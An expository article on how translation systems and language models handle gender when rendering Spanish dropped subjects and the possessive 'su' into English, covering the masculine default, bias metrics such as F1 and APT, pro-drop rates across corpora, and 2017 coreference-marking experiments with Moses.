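# Gender bias in translating Spanish dropped subjects and possessives into English, and how it is measured

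## How Spanish leaves gender unstated and English asks for it

A Spanish sentence about one person often doesn't show whether the person is a man or a woman. Spanish speakers usually leave out the subject pronoun, so "Llegó tarde" can mean "he arrived late" or "she arrived late", and the possessive "su" can mean "his" or "her". English requires a choice in both places, so a human or machine translator has to find the gender elsewhere in the text or guess it. Translation programs tend to write "he" and "his", sometimes about women whom the text has already named. Since at least 2017, researchers have counted how often that happens and tried to prevent it.

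Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a neural network trained on pairs of translated texts. A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose text model that translates on request. Both generate English one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and both have to translate Spanish sentences that can leave out the gender English usually states.

### A verb without its pronoun

The ending of a Spanish verb gives much of the information that a pronoun gives in English. "Llegué" means "I arrived", "llegamos" means "we arrived", and "llegaron" means "they arrived". According to the grammar of Spain's language academy, RAE (2010), subject and predicate agree in number and person. The verb form itself never varies with gender, so "llegó" can mean "he arrived", "she arrived" or "it arrived". It can also mean "you arrived", because the formal "you" ("usted") takes third-person verbs.

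Linguists call a subject that speakers leave unspoken a null subject, or dropped subject, and they call languages that permit it, such as Spanish, Italian and Turkish, pro-drop languages. Spanish has the pronouns "él" (he) and "ella" (she), but writers mostly save them for emphasis or to prevent confusion. In *Traducción de DeepL de los sujetos nulos de un texto literario español*, a study of how the translation program DeepL handles a chapter by the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, Cases Berbel and Nieto García (2021) write that the gender of a null subject comes only from the context and not from the sentence itself. That is slightly too strong, because an adjective in the same sentence can show the gender, although the verb alone cannot.

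Dropped subjects cause this difficulty only in the third person singular, when the subject is human, because English "I", "you", "we" and "they" have no gender. Rios and Tuggener (2017), in *Co-reference Resolution of Elided Subjects and Possessive Pronouns*, built a Spanish-English system that restored missing subjects. For third-person plural verbs, it could always supply "they" without working out who the subject was.

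English is also a fairly easy target language in one respect. To translate the English "it" into French, a translator needs the grammatical gender of the French noun that the pronoun replaces, which the English text does not contain. Rios and Tuggener point out that a person's gender stays the same from Spanish to English. If the information exists at all, it is therefore somewhere in the Spanish text.

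When a program fails to identify the dropped subject, the English translation may have no pronoun ("Arrived late"), an error any reader will notice because the sentence is ungrammatical. Or the translation may have the wrong pronoun. The sentence is then grammatical but has the wrong meaning, and a reader who doesn't know Spanish cannot detect the error from the sentence alone.

### What "su" can mean

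English "his" and "her" agree with the owner's gender, while Spanish "su" agrees only with the number of things owned: "su tren" is one train and "sus trenes" is several. The "s" in "sus" therefore doesn't show the owner's gender or how many owners there are. The longer form "suyo/suya" does change for gender, but it takes the gender of the thing owned. "La casa es suya" has a feminine ending because "casa" (house) is a feminine noun, even if the owner is a man. For this reason, *Machine Translation of Spanish Personal and Possessive Pronouns Using Anaphora Probabilities*, by Luong, Popescu-Belis and colleagues, treats both forms as leaving the owner's gender and number open.

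In *Los posesivos en español*, the linguist Bruna Radelli lists everything that "su" can stand for by replacing it with "de" (of) and a pronoun. Her list for "su tren" is as follows.

| "Su tren" in the sense of | The owner | English |
|---|---|---|
| el tren de él | a man | his train |
| el tren de ella | a woman | her train |
| el tren de tal cosa | a thing | its train |
| el tren de usted | one person, addressed formally | your train |
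| el tren de ustedes | several people, addressed together | your train |
| el tren de ellos | several men, or a mixed group | their train |
| el tren de ellas | several women | their train |
| el tren de tales cosas | several things | their train |

The eight senses of "su" correspond to five English words, and a translator must choose one each time. Spanish speakers find the overlap awkward too. Radelli, whose examples come largely from Mexican Spanish, reports that people very often say "de él" or "de ella" instead of "su", or keep "su" and add the owner afterward, as in "su casa de ustedes" (your house, literally "your house of you"). These fuller forms identify the owner, but a translation program needs context to interpret "su" alone.

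### Where the gender cue stands

A gender cue is anything in the source text that shows a person's gender: a name, a noun such as "hermana" (sister), an adjective ending, an explicit "ella". What a program can do about a dropped subject depends on where the cue stands. (The examples that follow ignore the formal "you", which would fit most of them.)

The cue to the subject's gender may be in the same clause. "Está cansada" has no stated subject, but "cansada" (tired) has a feminine ending, and for a man it would be "cansado". The correct English is "She is tired". English "tired" doesn't show gender, so the pronoun has to, and a program that translates the adjective and then fills in a default pronoun will lose that information.

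The cue may instead be in an earlier sentence. "Ana llegó tarde. Perdió su tren." means "Ana arrived late. She missed her train." The second Spanish sentence does not indicate gender. To translate it correctly, a program must link both the dropped subject of "perdió" and the possessive "su" to Ana, their antecedent (the person they refer to). Finding such links by program is called coreference resolution. Spanish grammar does not guarantee either link (Ana might have missed her brother's train), though a reader with no other information will assume both. Luong and colleagues give a similar pair for the possessive: "Mi hermana va a la escuela. Su escuela está detrás de la catedral." "Su escuela" means "her school" because "su" refers to the sister in the first sentence.

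A gender cue can also come late. In one test passage from *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024), the feminine "médica" (doctor) is the last word.

Sometimes the Spanish gives no cue to gender. If "Perdió su tren." is the entire text, the source is ambiguous. "He missed his train" and "She missed her train" are equally faithful, and a program can only guess. This ambiguity matters for any later measurement, because the same English can be right for one source and wrong for another. "He is tired" is a gender mistranslation of "Está cansada", because "cansada" is feminine. "He missed his train" is also a mistranslation if the text is about Ana, but it is legitimate if "Perdió su tren." stands alone.

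NMT systems traditionally translated one sentence at a time. Such a system translates "Perdió su tren." without the preceding sentence, "Ana llegó tarde.", so its input contains no cue to the subject's gender. The second sentence would be identical if the first were "Luis llegó tarde." A system that always gives the same output for the same input must therefore write the same pronoun for Ana and for Luis, and even if it is otherwise accurate, it will get one of them wrong.

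Stella (2021), in *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation*, gives the example of a text about Marie Curie. The first sentence names her, and the next begins "Recibió el Premio Nobel", which is mistranslated as "He received the Nobel Prize". In another example, "su carrera profesional" becomes "his professional career". According to Google's *A Dataset for Evaluating Gender Bias in ML Translation Models*, a case study of the same work, translating from a language without subject pronouns into one that requires gendered pronouns is especially difficult.

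LLMs accept whole passages, so in principle they can use context from outside the sentence they are translating, but that context is missing whenever somebody pastes in a single sentence. Even a cue that is present in the input may have no effect on the output. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLMs on English sentences that named a person only by occupation and showed the person's gender with a "he" or "she". The models had to translate the occupation into Italian, where most such nouns or their articles show gender. Llama 2, the general-purpose model of the three, got the gender right for 80.8% of the men and 23.3% of the women. These figures do not apply directly to Spanish-to-English translation, because the test ran in the reverse direction and the models are small by the standards of late 2026.

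### How the likeliest word becomes "he" every time

Why should a guess come out masculine? The answer needs no more than arithmetic.

At each step, a translation model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the Spanish and the English written so far. For "Perdió su tren." on its own, a model might give "he" 80% and "she" 20%. These numbers are made up, but the lean toward "he" is realistic because models learn it from text. In a corpus of news commentary from 2011, Rios and Tuggener found "he" and "his" almost 20,000 times and feminine pronouns roughly 3,000 times, a masculine share of about 87%.

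The program then has to choose one word. The usual rule is to pick the most likely, so at 80 to 20 it writes "He". After "He missed", "his" is far more likely than "her" as the translation of "su", so the sentence becomes "He missed his train", with two masculine words from one guess. The program produces the same result each time it translates this sentence.

Suppose 80 of 100 such sentences are about men and 20 are about women. The program is right 80% of the time overall, but its accuracy is 100% for the men and 0% for the women. Its probabilities favor men by four to one, yet every translation is masculine. This pattern of writing "he" or "his" when the program has found no gender cue is called the masculine default.

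The program could instead draw the word at random according to the probabilities, writing "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20%. It would then be right about 80% of the men and 20% of the women, for an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Always writing "he" scores 12 points higher, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy will choose that rule without considering gender.

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, tested this with a German-English system. They compared random drawing ("sampling") with beam search, a common procedure that keeps several candidate translations and outputs the most probable one. With sampling, the system produced "she" in 35% of the places where the human translation had it, and "her" in 33%. With beam search, the figures were 4% and 2%. Beam search also replaced feminine pronouns with masculine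 ones more often than sampling did, and never replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones.

Beam search normally yields much better translations, so the experimenters trained the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the data to give both systems the same score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the short training and not from the search. The results for translation into German are harder to attribute to short training. There, beam search pushed the output towards the feminine pronoun "sie", which is common because it means "she", "they" and one form of "you". Beam search favours whichever pronoun is more frequent, which in English is "he".

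Translation systems do not always write "he", because the probability of each pronoun depends on the rest of the sentence. "She" may be likelier for a housekeeper and "he" for a farmer, so choosing the likeliest word reproduces stereotypes as well as the general lean toward "he". *Translate With Care* (2025), a test of translation into English, includes cases in which choosing either gender would be a sign of bias. It reports that in those cases Google Translate wrote "he" 75.33% of the time and "she" 19.48%, and that GPT-4 had a similar preference.

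### Scoring the pronouns

An overall percentage may not show that a system got every sentence about women wrong, so studies use measures that separate women from men. One example can illustrate all of these measures. A test has 100 sentences about women and 100 about men, each with a cue to the person's gender, and the system uses either "he" or "she" in every translation.

| | System writes "she" | System writes "he" | Total |
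|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about a woman | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Sentence about a man | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Accuracy by gender is the share of pronouns the system gets right, counted separately for women and men. Here it is 35% for women and 95% for men. The gender gap is accuracy for men minus accuracy for women, which is 60 percentage points.

Recall for "she" is the share of true "she" cases that the system translates as "she". Here it is 35 out of 100, or 35%, the same as accuracy for women. Precision for "she" is the share of the system's "she" outputs that are right. Here it is 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. High precision with low recall is typical of a masculine default, because the system rarely writes "she" and usually does so only when there is good reason to.

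F1 combines the two into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.875 × 0.35 / (0.875 + 0.35) = 0.50

F1 is 50%, lower than the ordinary average of 87.5% and 35% (about 61%), because the formula pulls the result towards the lower of the two. A system therefore cannot make up for missing most of the women by being accurate about the few it finds. For "he" in the same table, precision is 95 out of 160 (59.4%), recall is 95%, and F1 is about 73%.

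Each of these numbers can mislead by itself. A program that wrote "she" in all 200 sentences would get every man wrong, yet its recall for "she" would be 100% and its precision 50%, giving an F1 of 66.7%, higher than that of the system in the table. The gender gap can also mislead, because it shrinks when a system gets worse at men. In the Italian experiment of Manna and colleagues, TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 trained further on translation data and translation instructions, had a gap of 20.9 points, against 57.5 for the original. Most of the reduction came from higher accuracy for women, which rose from 23.3% to 52.0%, but accuracy for men also fell, from 80.8% to 72.9%.

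Scores also depend on how a study counts translations that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, such as those with no pronoun or with "it" or "they". Manna and colleagues used a program to identify the gender in each Italian translation, and it found none in 9 to 13% of them. They counted those translations as mistakes, which lowers every accuracy figure.

### Errors and bias

Translating a sentence about Marie Curie as "He received the Nobel Prize" is an error, but one such error does not establish a bias. A bias is a pattern of errors that affects one group more than the other. The system in the table makes 70 mistakes in 200 sentences, 65 of them about women. Another system could also make 70 mistakes, 35 about women and 35 about men. Both would have an overall accuracy of 65%, but the second would have no gender gap and so would not be biased in this sense.

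Manna and colleagues instead define bias by its cause, as a systematic tendency to rely on learned statistical regularities where the context should determine the translation. A program can be biased in this sense without showing a gender gap. If it made every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man, whatever the text stated, it might show no gap on a test with equal numbers of each. To detect this, they use pairs of sentences that differ only in the cue and count a pair as correct only when both translations are right. Llama 2 got the gender right in 48.9% of single sentences but in both halves of only 13.1% of pairs, so much of its apparent success did not come from using the cue. The Spanish equivalent would be the Ana and Luis passages. A program that translates one sentence at a time and always gives the same output for the same input must score zero on them.

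When the source is ambiguous, a program can be biased without making an error. "He missed his train" is a correct translation of "Perdió su tren", but a program that always writes "he" there shows a bias that the Spanish does not justify. Manna and colleagues measured such a bias by replacing "he" and "she" in their English sentences with "they", which left no cue to gender. Neither gender was then correct, so they counted the outputs. Among the Italian outputs with a detectable gender, between 75% and 86% were masculine, depending on the model. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in translation, reports the same tendency in two more models and concludes that they actively apply a masculine rule when cues are missing. The evidence may not require a special rule, since always writing the most likely word would produce the same pattern.

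A count of this kind needs a baseline, and the choice is open to dispute. An even split between masculine and feminine is the obvious baseline when the text gives no information about the person. For a sentence about a nurse or a mechanic, one could argue for the actual share of women in the job, though a system that matched that share would still be guessing each person's gender.

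## How often Spanish drops the subject and how often translation restores it

A translation program has to supply a missing "he" or "she" only where the Spanish omits the subject. Published figures for how often Spanish does this, called the pro-drop rate, range from about 15% to 84%, and much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers counted.

The pro-drop rate depends on which verbs are counted. In a text with 1,000 verbs, 400 might have a dropped subject, 100 a pronoun such as "ella", and 500 a noun or a name, as in "Ana llegó tarde". The rate is 40% of all verbs, but 80% if the count leaves out the 500 with a noun or a name. The 40% is more useful for estimating how often a translator must find a pronoun, while the 80% describes how often Spanish speakers drop the subject instead of using a pronoun.

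### A hand count in the European Parliament

In *Improving Machine Translation of Null Subjects in Italian and Spanish*, Russo, Loáiciga and Gulati (2012) counted dropped subjects by hand in 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Italian sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings with translations. In the Spanish sentences, 1,312 of 3,184 verbs had a dropped subject, a rate they give as 41.17%. In the Italian sentences, 1,041 of 3,422 verbs did, or 30.42%.

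A higher rate of dropped subjects in Spanish than in Italian does not necessarily mean that Spanish speakers are more inclined to drop pronouns. "Le pido que intervenga" (I ask you to intervene) has two verbs with personal endings and so two dropped subjects, while the Italian "le chiedo di intervenire" uses an infinitive for the second verb and so has only one dropped subject. The rate also depends on how verbs are counted. Russo and colleagues counted one more verb in the Italian "potrà essere modificato" (it can be modified) than in the Spanish "se podrá corregir", which lowers the Italian rate.

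Of the Spanish 41.17%, 23.33 points are personal dropped subjects, which refer to someone or something, and 17.84 points are impersonal ones, which refer to nothing. "No es pedir demasiado" (It is not too much to ask) is impersonal. English needs an "it" there, but the word doesn't refer to a person, so the translation can't give anyone the wrong gender.

Most of the personal cases are harmless as well, because English needs "he" or "she" only when the subject is third-person singular and refers to a person. Russo and colleagues did not count those cases separately, but parliamentary speech is full of "I" and "we". For a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Getting the Null Subject Right with Neural Machine Translation*, Ferlito ran a grammar-analysis program over 50,000 Europarl sentences per language. Most first-person verbs had no stated subject, compared with about a third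 of third-person singular verbs.

### Stories, newspapers and conversation

Peral and Ferrández (2011), in *Translation of Pronominal Anaphora between English and Spanish*, report a higher rate of dropped subjects, 52.5% of 3,126 verbs. The rate was 57.3% in a mixed collection of stories, novel extracts and newspaper articles, and 25.6% in a telecommunications manual. However, their method looked for a subject only to the left of the verb, so it wrongly counted subjects after the verb, which are common in Spanish, as dropped. This happened in 716 of the 1,348 third-person cases. Without them, the rate falls to 926 of 3,126 verbs, or 29.6%.

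In the mixed collection, the same correction leaves 587 dropped third-person subjects among 2,654 verbs, or 22%. This is an upper limit on the share of verbs where gender could matter, because the 587 include plural subjects and subjects that refer to things. All but 28 had an antecedent earlier in the text, so the information a translator needed was usually available, though not always in the same sentence.

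Genre makes a large difference even when the counting method stays the same. In the companion study *Italian and Spanish Null Subjects*, Russo, Loáiciga and Gulati repeated their count on speeches by native Spanish speakers, because some of the first 1,000 sentences may have been translations into Spanish. They also counted 1,000 sentences from the economics pages of the newspaper *El Mundo*, where the rate of dropped subjects was only 14.56%, of which 9.58 points were personal. They attribute the low rate to the direct and explicit style of news.

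Linguists who study conversation usually count only the verbs where a speaker could either use the pronoun or leave it out. They exclude, for example, weather verbs and verbs whose subject is a thing, since Spanish speakers rarely use a pronoun for one. *Properties of pronominal subjects* (Posio 2018) cites data from Buenos Aires in which only 42% of clauses offered this choice and 55% required a silent subject. *The Emergence of Structured Variability in Morphosyntax* (Shin and Erker 2015) reports that speakers in most collections of speech use the pronoun in 20 to 40% of the places where they have the choice, so they drop it in 60 to 80%.

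| Kind of Spanish | Verbs counted | Pro-drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, first sample (Russo and colleagues) | all | 41.17% |
| Parliament, native speakers (Russo and colleagues) | all | 35.67% |
| Economic news (Russo and colleagues) | all | 14.56% |
| Mixed stories and articles (Peral and Ferrández) | all, with subjects after the verb treated as dropped | 57.3% |
| Technical manual (Peral and Ferrández) | all, with subjects after the verb treated as dropped | 25.6% |
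| Conversation, Mexico City (Posio) | those where the speaker has a choice | 78.3% |
| Conversation, Yucatán (Posio) | those where the speaker has a choice | 84.0% |
| Conversation, Dominican Republic (Posio) | those where the speaker has a choice | as low as 49% |

In the conversation studies, speakers drop "él" and "ella", the two singular pronouns that would settle a person's gender, more often than "yo" (I) and "tú" (you). They are also more likely to drop a pronoun when the subject is the same as that of the previous verb, so a translator can reasonably start by guessing that the subject hasn't changed.

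Even a human listener sometimes cannot identify a Spanish verb's subject. Shin and Erker recorded Mexican children aged six to eight telling stories and found 361 such verbs, 99% of them without a subject pronoun. One girl, retelling *Beauty and the Beast*, said that somebody "dejó su sombrero allí en la puerta" (left his or her hat there at the door). Neither the verb nor "su" shows whose hat it was. Shin and Erker reasonably excluded these verbs from their pro-drop rate because they could not classify them, but a machine translation system would still have to translate them.

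### Does the pronoun come back?

A second rate, the restoration rate, is the share of subjects dropped in the Spanish that appear as pronouns in the translation. By this measure, "Missed the train" is a failure and "He missed his train" is a success, even when the text is about Ana.

Older translation programs often failed to restore the subject. Russo and colleagues translated their 1,000 Spanish sentences into French, which also requires a subject, using Its-2, a rule-based system, and Moses, a statistical system trained on 55,000 sentence pairs. For personal dropped subjects, Its-2 left out the French pronoun in 40.70% of cases and wrote a wrong one in 3.50%. Moses left it out in 25.34% and wrote a wrong one in 2.02%. On the newspaper sentences, which used vocabulary that was not in its training data, Moses left out 75.80%.

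They then added a program that wrote the missing pronouns into the Spanish before Its-2 translated it, and another that corrected the French afterwards. The first program used the masculine form, such as "él", for every third-person subject. Missing pronouns fell from 40.70% to 23.04%, but wrong ones more than doubled, from 3.50% to 7.81%. Russo and colleagues suspected that restoring pronouns had made it harder to identify antecedents. They don't report how many of the new errors concerned women, but the masculine form is wrong whenever the subject is a woman, so restoring more pronouns can also add gender errors.

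In 2002, Peral and Ferrández tested the commercial program Systran's translations into English on the 559 dropped third-person subjects in their mixed collection whose antecedent appeared earlier in the text. It translated 266 (47.6%) correctly. In one mistake, it used "he" for a dropped subject that referred to "esa fusión" (that fusion). Their own program, which weighed several clues in the text, identified the right antecedent for 455 (81.4%). Choosing the nearest candidate that fitted was right for 54.9%.

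### Ferlito's test of neural systems

To find out whether neural systems had solved the problem, Ferlito trained three kinds on nearly two million Spanish-English sentence pairs from Europarl. Two were LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word. One of these had an attention mechanism, which lets the network reweigh the source words for each English word. The third was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. For the test set, Ferlito used a parser (a program that marks the grammatical links between words) to select 1,000 sentences, each with at least one verb without a subject, and then checked them by hand.

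The parser also analyzed the English output. Ferlito's formula for the missing-subject rate is:

missing = verbs without a subject / (verbs with a subject + verbs without a subject)

The denominator is the number of verbs in the English output, which can include verbs whose subject was not dropped in the Spanish. The result therefore only approximates the restoration rate.

| Spanish to English | BLEU | Correct subject | Wrong subject | Missing subject |
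|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 29.85 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| LSTM with attention | 42.44 | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Transformer | 44.01 | 88% | 3% | 9% |

Ferlito compares these figures with those for Its-2 and Moses and sees a large improvement. An improvement is believable, but its size is uncertain because the earlier translations were into French and human readers scored them.

Even the remaining 9 to 11% overstates the problem. English also allows a verb without a subject in some places, such as after "and" ("It is also a market approach and should work") and in commands ("Remember that you have one minute each"). Both examples, translated from Italian, are correct English, but a score that counts a missing pronoun as wrong, like one from 2017, could still penalize the first. Ferlito also found that many of the "wrong" subjects were acceptable alternatives, such as "this" for "it", or came from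 errors by the parser or the human translator, and expected the true error rate to be close to zero.

A low overall error rate can hide errors in gender. In a test dominated by "I" and "we", dropped subjects that refer to one woman may be very rare. If they made up 2% of dropped subjects, a program could translate all of them as "he" and add only 2 percentage points to its overall error rate. Webster and Pitler (2020), in *Scalable Cross Lingual Pivots to Model Pronoun Gender for Translation*, scored dropped feminine pronouns separately and report an F1 of only 30 to 51% for neural translation models.

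Ferlito examined gender in a separate experiment, using sentences whose source text had no gender cue. The human English translations used "she" in 62 of them and "he" in 100. The systems strongly preferred "he" for every source language, but Ferlito shows the results only in a bar chart, without exact percentages. Because either pronoun was possible, the test measured the systems' default to the masculine, not mistranslation. The quality of the Spanish set is open to doubt, because the sample sentence for "He took a shower" is "Darse una ducha", an infinitive meaning "to take a shower", which has no subject to restore.

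The preference may come partly from the training data. On the English side of the Spanish-English pairs, 30,908 sentences had "he" as a subject and 8,470 had "she", a masculine share of 78%. Ferlito removed "he" sentences until the two were equal, and in another version until "she" outnumbered "he". The systems trained on these data wrote "he" less often, but for Spanish, Italian and Greek, "she" did not increase to match. They wrote "it" or changed the sentence. The Italian for "He has done a remarkable job" became "It has done a remarkable job".

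This would not show up in either of the usual scores. The new sentence has a subject, so it counts as a success in the restoration rate. The BLEU score for Spanish even rose, from 44.01 to 45.33 in the version with the most "she". Using fewer masculine pronouns is an improvement only if the replacements still refer to people.

### From a rate to evidence of bias

A pro-drop rate measures how often Spanish texts omit the subject, and so indicates how often a translation program must supply one. It helps measure bias only when combined with error rates for each gender, because a program could supply subjects equally well for women and men whether the rate is 15% or 80%.

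If a program gets the gender wrong for 40% of dropped subjects that refer to women and 5% of those that refer to men, it misgenders 40 women and 5 men in a text with 100 of each. In a text of the same length with 20 of each, it misgenders 8 women and 1 man. The gap in error rates is 35 percentage points in both texts, but the first translation has five times as many errors.

Writers could also drop subject pronouns at different rates for women and men. For example, they might drop 90 of 100 for women and 60 of 100 for men. A program that always translates a written "ella" or "él" correctly, and gets 10% of dropped subjects wrong for either gender, would then misgender 9 women and 6 men. Women fare worse despite the equal error rate on dropped subjects because writers use a gendered pronoun for them less often.

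Nobody seems to have published a pro-drop rate split by the gender of the person referred to, so there is no evidence of a difference in either direction. Shin and Erker treat "él" and "ella" as one category. The gender differences that linguists report are between speakers. Posio cites studies in which women use subject pronouns slightly more than men do, whoever they are talking about. Google's translated biographies can't be used to estimate the rates, because their Spanish drops pronouns by design. An estimate would need ordinary Spanish texts in which human readers had identified who each dropped subject and each written pronoun refers to.

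## Marking the missing gender in the Spanish text, two experiments of 2017

A program can try to work out whom each dropped subject and each "su" refers to, and write that person's gender into the Spanish before translation. Two Swiss teams did this in 2017. Rios and Tuggener marked dropped subjects and possessives. Luong and colleagues, who included Rios and Tuggener, marked possessives and written pronouns such as "ella", but not dropped subjects.

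Both experiments used Moses, the statistical system that Russo and colleagues had also tested. NMT has since replaced systems of this kind. Moses is phrase-based: it builds a large table from translated texts, pairing short Spanish word sequences with possible English equivalents and their probabilities, and assembles a translation from the entries. A second component, the language model, is trained only on English text and favors word sequences that are common in English. Neither component tracks which person a word refers to. If "su" refers to a woman named ten words earlier, Moses can hardly use that fact unless someone marks it next to "su".

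The experiments are still useful for measurement because they separate cases where the program failed to identify the person from cases where it identified her and the translation was still wrong.

### From a bare verb to "dummy-she"

Rios and Tuggener adapted CorZu, a coreference program that Tuggener had developed for German, to Spanish. CorZu groups expressions that refer to the same person or thing into a chain, whose members must all have the same gender. In the Spanish version, a verb without a subject can join a chain as if it were a pronoun. Its missing subject then takes the gender of the other members, for example feminine if one of them is "madre" (mother).

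The program next inserted an artificial word, a dummy, before each such verb. It also attached the owner's gender to "su" and "sus". "Ana llegó tarde. Perdió su tren." would become "Ana llegó tarde. dummy-she perdió su-fem-sg tren." There were several dummies for the third person:

| Dummy | What the program has concluded about the subject |
|---|---|
| dummy-she | a woman |
| dummy-he | a man |
| dummy-hum | a person of unknown gender |
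| dummy-nonhum | a thing mentioned elsewhere |
| dummy-it | nothing that could be a person, as in "es posible que" (it is possible that) |
| dummy-they | any plural subject |

Verbs whose dropped subject was "I", "you" or "we" also received dummies, which didn't require coreference. Rios and Tuggener then trained Moses on 83,000 sentence pairs of news commentary with the markers in place, so that it could learn to translate "dummy-she" as "she" just as it learned to translate "tren" as "train". They set aside another 5,000 pairs for testing.

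Many markers were wrong before any translation began. Spanish subjects can follow the verb, where they look just like objects. In a trial of 1,000 sentences, the grammar-analysis program recognized only about 87% of the subjects. When it misses a subject, the verb seems to have none and may get a dummy it doesn't need. On a standard test of Spanish coreference, CorZu reached an F1 of 65% for dropped subjects and 72% for possessives. These scores were respectable for the time, as the best earlier system had scored 62% and 74%.

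### The mother in "Mao's China at 60"

The English version of one test text has the same wording as *Mao's China at 60*, an article in The Moscow Times by Chris Patten, the last British governor of Hong Kong. The Spanish is therefore almost certainly a translation of Patten's English, and the "reference translation" that the program has to match is the original. Patten describes a Chinese journalist's mother who left a comfortable life at an American university to return to China after 1949, and whose family then suffered under Mao's campaigns. The Spanish mentions "la madre" once and then refers to her four times in words that don't show gender.

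| Spanish | Patten's English | Moses without markers | Moses with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| consideraba (no subject) | she believed | regarded (no subject) | she regarded |
| su familia | her family | his family | her family |
| su vida | her life | his life | her life |
| su ánimo | this mood | his mood | her mood |

Without markers, Moses omitted the subject referring to the mother and used "his" for her family, her life and her mood. Translating one sentence at a time explains only half of these errors, because "la madre" is in the same sentence as "consideraba" and "su familia". With markers, Moses got all four right. The English is still clumsy ("she regarded the sacrifices her family were warranted"), but a reader can now tell whose family it is.

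### Why "dummy-she" often matched no English word

Before Moses can learn that one expression translates another, an alignment program has to match the words in each Spanish sentence with those in its English counterpart. A Spanish word can also match nothing. Rios and Tuggener report how often each marker matched each English word, as a share of all its occurrences:

| Marker | Most frequent matches |
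|---|---|
| dummy-he | "he" 0.317, nothing 0.188, "it" 0.126 |
| dummy-she | nothing 0.277, "she" 0.245, "it" 0.114, "he" 0.082 |
| su-masc-sg | "his" 0.532, "its" 0.136, "their" 0.110 |
| su-fem-sg | "her" 0.370, "his" 0.179, "its" 0.144, "their" 0.109 |

So the most likely translation of "dummy-she" was no word at all. Rios and Tuggener attribute this to the imbalance in the corpus, which has almost 20,000 cases of "he" and "his" but only about 3,000 feminine forms. Wrong coreference links do more damage in the smaller group. Suppose the program gives the wrong marker to 5% of the cases of each gender. Then 1,000 masculine cases join 2,850 feminine ones under the feminine marker, and 26% of its uses are wrong. Only 150 feminine cases join 19,000 masculine ones under the masculine marker, and less than 1% of its uses are wrong. The translations learned for the feminine marker would be far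 worse, even though the program is equally accurate for both genders.

This directly explains matches such as "dummy-she" with "he". Most dummies that matched nothing probably did not belong there. If the program overlooked the Spanish verb's subject, the English has a noun in that place and no pronoun for the dummy to match. Such errors also have a larger effect where there are few correct cases.

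The pronouns in the language model's training text were mostly masculine and neuter, so Moses sometimes translated "dummy-she" as "he" or "it" despite the marker. Rios and Tuggener added 7.2 million English sentences with feminine pronouns to that text, which reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. As a last resort, they added a rule that corrected a masculine pronoun when the marker was feminine, and the reverse. The rule left "it" unchanged even when the marker was for a person, because the coreference link was wrong in most such cases. After this correction, a remaining "he" for a woman indicated that the marker's gender was wrong or missing.

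### Accuracy of Pronoun Translation

BLEU, the measure of word overlap, barely registered any of this. It rose from 38.378 to 38.504 on the 5,000 test sentences, because pronouns are a small share of the words. Rios and Tuggener therefore also used Accuracy of Pronoun Translation (APT), a score that compares only the pronouns with those of a human translation. Miculicich Werlen and Popescu-Belis (2017), in *Validation of an Automatic Metric for the Accuracy of Pronoun Translation (APT)*, define it in two steps. First, an alignment program finds the English counterpart of each source pronoun in the human translation and in the program's output. Then APT assigns each pair to one of six cases:

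1. The two pronouns are the same.
2. They differ, but a list prepared in advance treats them as equivalent.
3. They differ and are not equivalent.
4. The program's output has no pronoun.
5. The human translation has no pronoun.
6. Neither has one.

Each case has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and *n* is the number of pronouns in it:

APT = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₆n₆) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₆)

A user can also discard a case, which removes it from both the numerator and the denominator. Rios and Tuggener gave full weight to the first case and none to the others, so their APT is the share of pronouns identical to those in the human translation. The passage about the mother scores 0 out of 4 without markers and 3 out of 4 with them. The marked version misses the fourth because Patten wrote "this mood", so the "her" in "her mood" has no pronoun to match.

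Besides the 5,000 sentences, Rios and Tuggener scored three articles with many feminine pronouns: Patten's, one about the German chancellor Angela Merkel, and one about the South Korean president Park Geun-hye. They also inserted the correct coreference links into these articles by hand, to see how good the translation could get if the program never mistook one person for another.

| APT | 5,000 sentences | Mao's China | Merkel | Park |
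|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dropped subjects, number** | 4,196 | 23 | 13 | 15 |
| without markers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| automatic markers | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| hand-made links | | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| **Possessives, number** | 1,735 | 23 | 17 | 27 |
| without markers | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| automatic markers | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| hand-made links | | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

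The gain for dropped subjects, from 0.28 to 0.43, is large, but it may have little to do with gender. A dummy marks where English needs a pronoun, which helps Moses with "we" and "they" as much as with "she", and Rios and Tuggener do not split the score by gender. They also point out that they could score only the dropped subjects their program detected, so the figures leave out any it missed.

The first row gives an indirect sign of bias in translating possessives. Moses without markers matched 51% of possessives in the 5,000 sentences, but only 18 to 30% in the three articles chosen for their feminine pronouns. The articles may also have been harder in other ways, and 67 possessives is a small sample.

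The hand-made links raised the score to 0.67 for all pronouns together in each of the three articles, and the automatic markers fell well short of that. In the Merkel article, CorZu failed to attach a gender to some of the chains that referred to her. It marked those verbs and possessives as belonging to a person of unknown gender, and Moses mostly defaulted to masculine forms when translating them. BLEU for that article fell from 36.142 to 35.188. The Park article has a paragraph about the president's father, Park Chung-hee. Since father and daughter both appear in the text as "Park", CorZu merged the two and gave the daughter some masculine markers.

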